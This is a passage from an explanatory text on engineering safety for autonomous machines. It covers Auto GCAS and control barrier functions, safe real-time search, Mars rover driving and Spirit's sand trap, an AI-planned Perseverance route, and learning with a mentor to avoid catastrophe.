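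In doubtful cases, a Simplex system normally switches to the simple controller, while Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge if its monitors find a fault. The better choice depends on how much harm the fallback itself can do. A slow robot can usually stop safely, but a jet that pulls up because its position estimate is wrong may leave a formation and hit another aircraft. Cruise's car would have done better with a check like Auto GCAS's on its decision to pull over.

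### Braking early or late

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then acts with full force. Engineers can also tighten the limits gradually, by using control barrier functions, the method behind the formula in FreeBar. They choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and require that

dh/dt ≥ −kh

h may shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. It can never fall faster than the exponential curve h₀e^(−kt), which stays above zero, so an agent that starts inside the set stays inside.

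For the vehicle and the wall, h can be the distance left over after braking:

h = x − v²/(2a)

If u is the vehicle's acceleration, then x shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u, so dh/dt is −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

The table shows the highest acceleration this allows at a speed of 10 metres per second with a = 5. Negative numbers mean the vehicle has to brake.

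| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Limit on u for k = 1 | Limit on u for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | +15 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 | +5 |
| 12.5 m | 2.5 m | −3.75 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

With k = 1 the vehicle can hold its speed until it is 20 metres away, and then needs to brake only gently. Raising k to 4 lets it hold its speed until it is 12.5 metres away, but it must then brake harder. A very large k behaves much like Auto GCAS, which suits a pilot who often dives towards the ground on purpose. A robot that carries people or hot soup would do better with a small k.

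The calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond on any modern processor, and it can correct the output of a planner that needs seconds. The calculation assumes that the machine checks the condition continuously and responds at once. A real machine needs an extra margin for the time between checks and the delay in its brakes.

### Dead ends in real-time search

A planner that has to act before it has finished searching can get into a state with no way out. In *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Ruml describes real-time search, in which a program looks ahead for a limited time, commits to the first step of the most promising path, and searches again from the next state. Such programs can update their estimates to avoid endlessly revisiting the same states. For instance, a robot that enters a blind alley learns that the alley is less promising than it looked and turns back.

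That works only if the robot can turn back. A vehicle that accelerates towards a bend may be going too fast to brake or steer in time by its next search, and a correct estimate is then no use. If each hurried decision has a 1 per cent chance of leading to such a dead end, the vehicle has only a 13 per cent chance of making 200 decisions without reaching one. A 1 per cent error rate would be excellent for a mail sorter, but it is far too high for an agent that can't undo its mistakes.

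Bence Cserna and colleagues therefore proposed that the program use part of its search time to prove that the vehicle has a safe way out. For example, if the program can examine 1,000 states before each decision, it might use 600 to look for the best route and 400 to check whether the vehicle can still stop after the first step of that route. If the check succeeds, the program commits to the step and stores the plan for stopping. If the check fails, the program tries another step. If it can't prove any step safe in time, it follows the stopping plan it stored at the previous decision.

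The vehicle may take a longer route because the search has fewer states left for finding a good one, but running out of planning time no longer puts the vehicle in danger. This guarantee also requires that the program can recognise a safe final state, such as standing still away from traffic, and that the world behaves as the search predicts.

Even without dead ends, an agent that will learn more after its next step should favor a step that leaves it several good options. In an example that Ruml takes from Pemberton and Korf (1995), an agent chooses between two places, each of which leads to two branches. Every branch has two possible last steps with costs between 0 and 1, which the agent learns only when it reaches the place it chose. Before the last step, the lowest-cost branch costs 0.79 through the first place and 0.86 through the second, so the first looks better. But both branches at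 the second place cost 0.86, so the agent can choose the lowest-cost of all four last steps there. The expected total is about 1.066 for the first place and 1.060 for the second, which makes the second slightly better.

### The price of always having a way out

How much speed an agent has to give up depends on what it assumes about how others will move. The F-16 has a much easier problem than a car among pedestrians, because the ground doesn't move. Suppose that a car must be able to stop before a pedestrian could step in front of it. If the pedestrian stands one metre from its lane and can walk at 1.5 metres per second, the car has 0.67 seconds to stop. With a latency of 0.1 seconds and the brakes from the example above, it can drive at no more than 2.8 metres per second, about 10 kilometres an hour. Few people would accept such a car on an ordinary street. If its designers assume instead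 that people on the pavement usually stay there, the car can drive faster, but it is then guaranteed to stop in time only when that assumption holds.

The model can also be wrong because Auto GCAS checks a map of terrain heights, which doesn't include other aircraft. A pull-up that avoids the ground could therefore cause a mid-air collision. Engineers developed a second system to prevent these collisions, with nine different escape manoeuvres, and had to make sure neither system steered the aircraft into the danger the other was meant to prevent.

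Some machines have no single fallback that works everywhere. Burns gives the example of a heavily loaded transport aircraft, which may be unable to climb over a mountain and would have to turn away. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* tested versions for heavy aircraft that check three or five escape paths. Each additional path lets the system recognise more states as recoverable but takes more computing. Standing still isn't always safe for a robot in a crowd, as the agents in RT-Safe showed, and a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through closing an artery.

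Computing all of R in advance is possible only for simple machines. The state of the vehicle above is described by two numbers, distance and speed. An arm with seven joints needs 14, a position and a speed for each joint. With 100 levels for each number, there are 10²⁸ states, more than a computer checking a billion per second could get through in the age of the universe. Auto GCAS avoids this by testing a single manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. This makes the check fast, but the system can't predict whether the pilot is heading for a valley from which the pull-up will no longer work. It has to detect the problem while the manoeuvre still clears the terrain, which requires a map that reaches far enough ahead.

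### Filters around learned policies

A learned policy is a natural candidate for this kind of protection, because nobody can verify its millions or billions of weights one by one. The filter can be built without understanding how the policy works. It predicts the state each proposed movement would lead to and allows the movement only if the fallback would still work from that state.

The VLA-controlled arm that moved at half a metre per second could travel 20 centimetres before it responded to a hand. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs only another 2.5 centimetres to stop. A filter with its own sensor and a delay of 10 milliseconds would let the arm stop within 3 centimetres without a faster VLA.

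The filter can be no more reliable than its sensor, and detecting a hand among tools and cloth is much harder than looking up the height of a mountain. The filter's designers also have to balance false alarms against late stops, as Uber's designers did.

A filter prevents only the harm its designers have defined. One that keeps a robot arm from hitting a patient won't stop the arm from handing over the wrong medicine. Collisions with the ground are unusually easy to define. After a filter pulls a jet out of a dive, the pilot can decide what to do next, but a robot that has stopped safely still needs a plan for continuing its task, and the filter doesn't provide one.

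## Mars rovers that stop, check and ask

A rover on Mars can usually stop and wait while people on Earth make a new plan. The rocks around it stay where they are, so a plan made overnight works as well as one made in a second. But nobody can tow or repair a rover, so one bad drive may end its mission.

Waiting uses up limited driving time, because a solar-powered rover can drive for only part of the day and has to be in a sunny position before winter. If it checks every step as carefully as possible, it may never reach the rocks that scientists want to study.

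### A slow connection and a slow computer

Radio signals take between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on where the two planets are (Maimone 2009, *Planetary Rover Systems*). A driver steering by joystick would not see a rock until long after the rover had hit it. Operators therefore usually send a list of commands once per Martian day, or sol, and see the results later.

Between transmissions, the rover depends on its own computer. Radiation can damage ordinary chips or corrupt their data, so engineers use radiation-hardened ones, which are much slower. The rover Spirit, which landed in 2004, had a 20-megahertz processor. Counting wheel turns isn't enough to work out how far a rover has gone, because wheels also turn when they spin in sand. Spirit's only way to detect this slip during a drive was visual odometry, which calculates the distance travelled by comparing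 images from before and after a short movement. *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*, a paper on how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) drove Spirit, reports that each update took roughly three minutes of processing. Updating every 70 centimetres on a 70-metre drive would have taken five hours of computing.

### Blind drives and drives that look ahead

The operators could avoid most of this computing with a blind drive, in which they chose a route from images of the ground and the rover followed it without looking for hazards. *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (2009) records that Spirit's twin, Opportunity, drove 66, 71 and 74 metres blind on three sols in 2009, stopping regularly to check for slip. The rovers also had a simple reactive layer that stopped them if they tilted too far or their suspension bent beyond a set limit. But a blind drive is safe only as far as people can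 judge the ground from the images.

Beyond that point, the rover has to find hazards itself. JPL's *Mobility* describes how Curiosity, which landed in 2012, does this. The rover stops, turns its cameras to three angles, works out the shape of the ground, chooses a path, drives 50 to 100 centimetres and then repeats the cycle. At its average speed, each cycle takes roughly two to four minutes, and the wheels turn for only 12 to 24 seconds of that.

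Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does almost all of this work while its wheels are turning.

| Mode | Rover | Speed or distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blind drive with slip checks | Opportunity | 66–74 m per sol |
| Stop, compute, drive | Curiosity | 15–18 m per hour |
| Plan while driving | Perseverance | about 110 m per hour |
| Wheels at full speed, no stops | Curiosity or Perseverance | about 150 m per hour |

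Perseverance's sixfold gain in speed over Curiosity comes from its cameras and computing, since its wheels are no faster. Wider-angle cameras let it use one pair of images per step instead of three. A second processor with a specialised chip handles the images in a few seconds, while the main computer would need about a minute. At full speed, the rover would travel 2.5 metres during a minute of processing but only about 20 centimetres during five seconds, so the faster processor gives it much more current information.

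The rover's estimate of its position is still slightly out of date, because the rover keeps moving between taking an image and working out where it was when it took it. It plans each step from where it expects the current one to end. The game-playing programs and VLASH handled their delays in much the same way. JPL says that making this safe for the rover took extensive analysis and testing.

Perseverance also judges hazards more precisely than Curiosity. Curiosity's software treats the rover as a disc, which makes planning simple but rules out gaps that the rover could pass through lengthwise. Perseverance's software accounts for the rover's orientation, so the rover can pass between rocks that are closer together. Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's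 Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, a record for one sol at the time (shown in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025). Curiosity would need at least 23 hours to cover the same distance. Perseverance has probably driven farther in one sol since, because in October Verma wrote about a new set of tracks in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026). By June 2026, Perseverance had covered the length of a marathon in five years and four months. Opportunity took 11 years and two months, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026).

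### How Spirit got stuck

Better hazard detection might not have saved Spirit, because the hazard was underground. In April 2009 the rover was driving backwards toward a mound called Von Braun, dragging its right front wheel, which had failed in 2006. Its wheels broke through a hard crust into soft sand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2009 | Spirit stops about 2 metres short of the sand trap |
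| 23 April | On its next drive, the wheels start to sink |
| 28 April | It moves about 14 centimetres |
| 28 April–6 May | Five more drives gain a few centimetres in all |
| 7 May | The team suspends driving |
| 17 November | Attempts to free the rover begin |
| 28 November | The right rear wheel stops working |
| 26 January 2010 | NASA declares Spirit a stationary research station |
| 22 March 2010 | Last contact |

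Arvidson, Bell and colleagues (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, found that the crust was thin and rich in sulfates, and that the rover had been on the side of a shallow crater 8 metres wide. Sand had filled the crater long before, and the crust hid it, so the planners didn't know the ground would give way. According to JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*, computer problems had kept Spirit parked two metres from the trap for 15 days. But more time to study the same images would probably not have revealed it.

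A physical test might have shown that the soil was weak. Months later, the team measured the soil's strength by pressing one of the tools on Spirit's arm into it. But the arm was at the front and the rover had been driving backwards, so it would have had to turn around to test the ground it was about to cross, and it could not do this for every metre of a long journey.

Up to 23 April, the operators could have avoided the trap by taking another route. It is less clear how long the rover could still have escaped after that. Opportunity had got stuck in sand earlier in the mission, and the team had simply backed it out, according to Student Life's *Mars rover on its last wheels* (2009). Spirit tried to back out too, but it had only five working wheels and was digging itself in. Engineers measure slip as

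slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels turned)

JPL's *Spirit's View from "Troy"* (2009) reports that slip was over 99 per cent in the last drives before the team suspended driving. At that level, a metre of wheel rotation moves the rover less than a centimetre, and the rest of the rotation digs the wheels in.

The drivers' usual approach may have made this worse. Jake Matijevic, the chief rover engineer, told Rayl (2009), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, that drivers typically planned to escape completely and continue along the route, rather than to move a few centimetres. Even after the drives up to 6 May, the team expected that getting out would just take many more days of driving, according to its status report, which Baalke (2009) reposted in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. The team stopped when one wheel had stalled and others had sunk about hub-deep. JPL's *Mars and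 Earth Activities Aim to Get Spirit Rolling Again* (2009) adds that the rover's belly might have been touching rocks, and a photograph later confirmed that it was touching one.

Stopping after the first signs of heavy slip would have left the wheels less deeply buried. The rover might still have been stuck, because the crust had already broken and a front wheel no longer worked.

### Six months of tests and a Martian winter

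The team then became very careful. Engineers built a copy of the site from clay and powdered fossil algae, put a rock under a test rover's belly and tried 11 manoeuvres. NASA's *Mission News* (2010) describes the tests almost day by day. The engineers knew the copy was imperfect, because Mars has weaker gravity and the soil there has no moisture. They also used a lighter test rover and a computer model, and asked outside experts to review the plan.

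On 17 November Spirit stopped after less than a second because it detected more sideways tilt than the tight safety limits allowed. By the end of the month its wheels had turned far enough to drive 9.5 metres, but it had moved only 16 millimetres forward. In mid-January the team tried driving backwards, with the wheels steering from side to side before each step. Two drives gained about 6.5 centimetres, roughly twice as much as two months of driving forwards. The rover moved 34 centimetres between 15 January and 8 February, but then no longer had enough sunlight to continue.

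The long preparation was reasonable when it began. Wind had cleaned the solar panels in spring, which gave the team power and time, and another hurried drive could have buried the rover further. But the best results came just before winter, so an earlier start might have freed it. Nobody can know, because the rear wheel might also have failed earlier, and the team had not learned from tests on Earth how much better driving backwards would work on Mars.

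Spirit spent the winter tilted 9 degrees away from the sun, and Wikipedia's *Spirit (rover)* records that NASA stopped trying to contact it in May 2011. It had worked for more than six years on a mission planned for three months. Being stuck led to some discoveries, such as soil with the highest sulfur content measured on Mars up to then. But Spirit never reached Von Braun, and it drove 7.7 kilometres in total, while Opportunity went on to drive more than 42.

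### A route written by an AI model

Planning a safe route is a lot of work for people, even when the rover can avoid obstacles itself. Perseverance sees the ground only from where it is, so operators give it waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, it followed waypoints that an AI model had chosen, the first such drives on another planet.

The model was Anthropic's Claude. According to NASA, it received images from an orbiting camera and terrain slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the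 rover's programming language.

JPL ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions, before sending them to Mars. People also reviewed the route. According to NASA's announcement, the AI planned it without input from human route planners, but Anthropic says the rover's drivers made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

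Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the second drive took two and a half hours, so the rover averaged 98 metres per hour. Its own navigation software still steered it around obstacles between the waypoints.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even a planner that failed half the time would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. The simulation could test whether the commands worked on the terrain in the data, but it couldn't detect soft sand that was missing from the data, so a route over a hidden crust like the one that trapped Spirit might have passed every check.

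The drives also tested planning without much time pressure. The model ran on Earth, and a few more minutes of computing would not have affected the rover as long as the commands were ready for the day's transmission. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but they were involved in the project, and the company that sells the model published their estimate. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) still said NASA was testing AI route planning, and NASA does not seem to have announced another AI-planned drive by then.

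### What a day of checking is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wild land, and explained why it can be better to delay a step that nobody can undo. An owner who builds can't restore the land, but one who waits can still build next year. If the owner will know more by then, waiting has additional value because it keeps both options open.

The same reasoning applies to a rover at the edge of ground that may be unsafe to cross. In an invented example, a day's drive is worth 1 and the rest of the mission is worth 500. Driving on now carries a 1 per cent risk of getting stuck permanently. A check takes a day and reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent.

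| Choice | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from getting stuck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive now | 0 | 1% × 500 = 5 | 5 |
| Check first | 1 | 0.1% × 500 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

More generally, the check is worthwhile if

(p − q) × M > c

where p is the risk without the check, q the risk with it, M the value of the rest of the mission and c the cost of the check. With these risks, the rover should check as long as the rest of the mission is worth more than about 111 days of driving. Near the end of its life, it should take the risk. It should also skip the check on easy ground. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent to begin with and the check reduces it to 0.01 per cent, a day of waiting saves 0.45 and costs 1.

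Small risks add up over a long mission. Suppose the rover has 500 days left and every drive carries the 1 per cent risk. If it drives every day, it can expect to complete about 98 drives before it gets stuck. If it spends every other day on a check, it can make at most 250 drives, but it can expect to complete 221, more than twice as many as without the checks.

This reasoning holds only if the check provides new information. Spirit's 15 days next to the trap provided none about the ground beneath the crust, so that wait had none of the value that Arrow and Fisher described. The example also assumes that each day of waiting does equally little harm, which was no longer true for Spirit once winter approached.

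### Why trial and error fails around traps

The operators in the example know the risks. The problem is harder for a machine that has to learn them from experience, because learning about a trap that way may end its mission.

Researchers often measure learning by regret, which is how much less the agent achieves than the best possible policy would have. A good learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Vanessa Kosoy, points out that this is impossible in general if the world contains traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

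Suppose a rover can go left or right, and one route is a sand trap. The routes look the same, and the rover can test one only by driving onto it. A rule that always picks the same side fails if the trap is on that side, and a rover that never moves achieves nothing. Thinking faster doesn't help, because the rover has no evidence about which route is safe.

According to Kosoy, most learning methods with a mathematical guarantee avoid this difficulty by assuming either that no mistake is fatal or that the agent can start again after a failure, as Ace did after each lost point. Neither assumption holds for the only rover at a site on Mars.

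Kosoy instead lets the agent hand some of its decisions to an advisor. She proves a limit on the agent's regret that holds even if there are traps and the agent cannot restart. The proof assumes that the real world matches one of a finite list of models the agent considers, each with a finite number of situations, and that the advisor can avoid the traps. A rover's surroundings fit the first assumption only roughly, and a list without buried craters would not cover what happened to Spirit.

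### Learning with a limited number of questions

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study a related problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). At each step the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff μ, the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product

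μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is the chance of getting through all T steps. Unlike in the mail sorter's total, good results can't make up for a disaster here, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Even a payoff of 0.999 at each of 500 steps leaves only a 61 per cent chance of survival, while 0.9999 leaves 95 per cent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell want the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. They prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Both goals can be met if the agent can apply an answer to similar situations and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn.

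A simplified example shows how the number of questions can fall. Suppose the mentor crosses every slope up to some fixed angle and refuses all steeper ones, but the rover doesn't know the angle. The rover asks about a slope of 10 degrees, which the mentor crosses, and one of 20 degrees, which the mentor refuses. It can then cross anything up to 10 degrees and avoid anything of 20 or more without asking. If the mentor later crosses a slope of 15 degrees, only slopes between 15 and 20 remain doubtful. If the slopes come in random order, spread evenly over a range with the mentor's limit in the middle, the rover asks about 14 questions in the first 1,000 slopes and only four or five in the next 9,000. But if the rover kept meeting slopes inside the doubtful range, it would have to keep asking.

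The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would lose the rover half the time, an agent that learns perfectly would too. Spirit's drivers were the mentors, and they chose the route that trapped it. The rover also has to recognise when it should ask. The crust Spirit drove onto gave no clear sign of what lay beneath, so an agent that had learned from safe drives over similar-looking ground might have driven onto it without asking.

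### An answer that comes too late

In this model, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A physical agent has to ensure this itself. It must ask while it is in a recoverable state and stay in one until the answer arrives. A rover that kept driving at full speed during a 40-minute exchange with Earth would cover about 100 metres, so it has to stop before it asks. On firm ground, stopping only causes a delay. Standing still was less safe in the simulated city, and Cruise's car may have started to pull over before its remote staff could intervene.

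Unlike a rover, a spacecraft landing on Mars can't stop and wait for an answer from Earth. The descent from the top of the atmosphere takes about seven minutes, while a question and its answer take at least eight. For Perseverance's landing, people therefore judged beforehand which places were safe. According to JPL, an onboard navigation system located the spacecraft relative to the terrain during the descent and guided it to one of those places.
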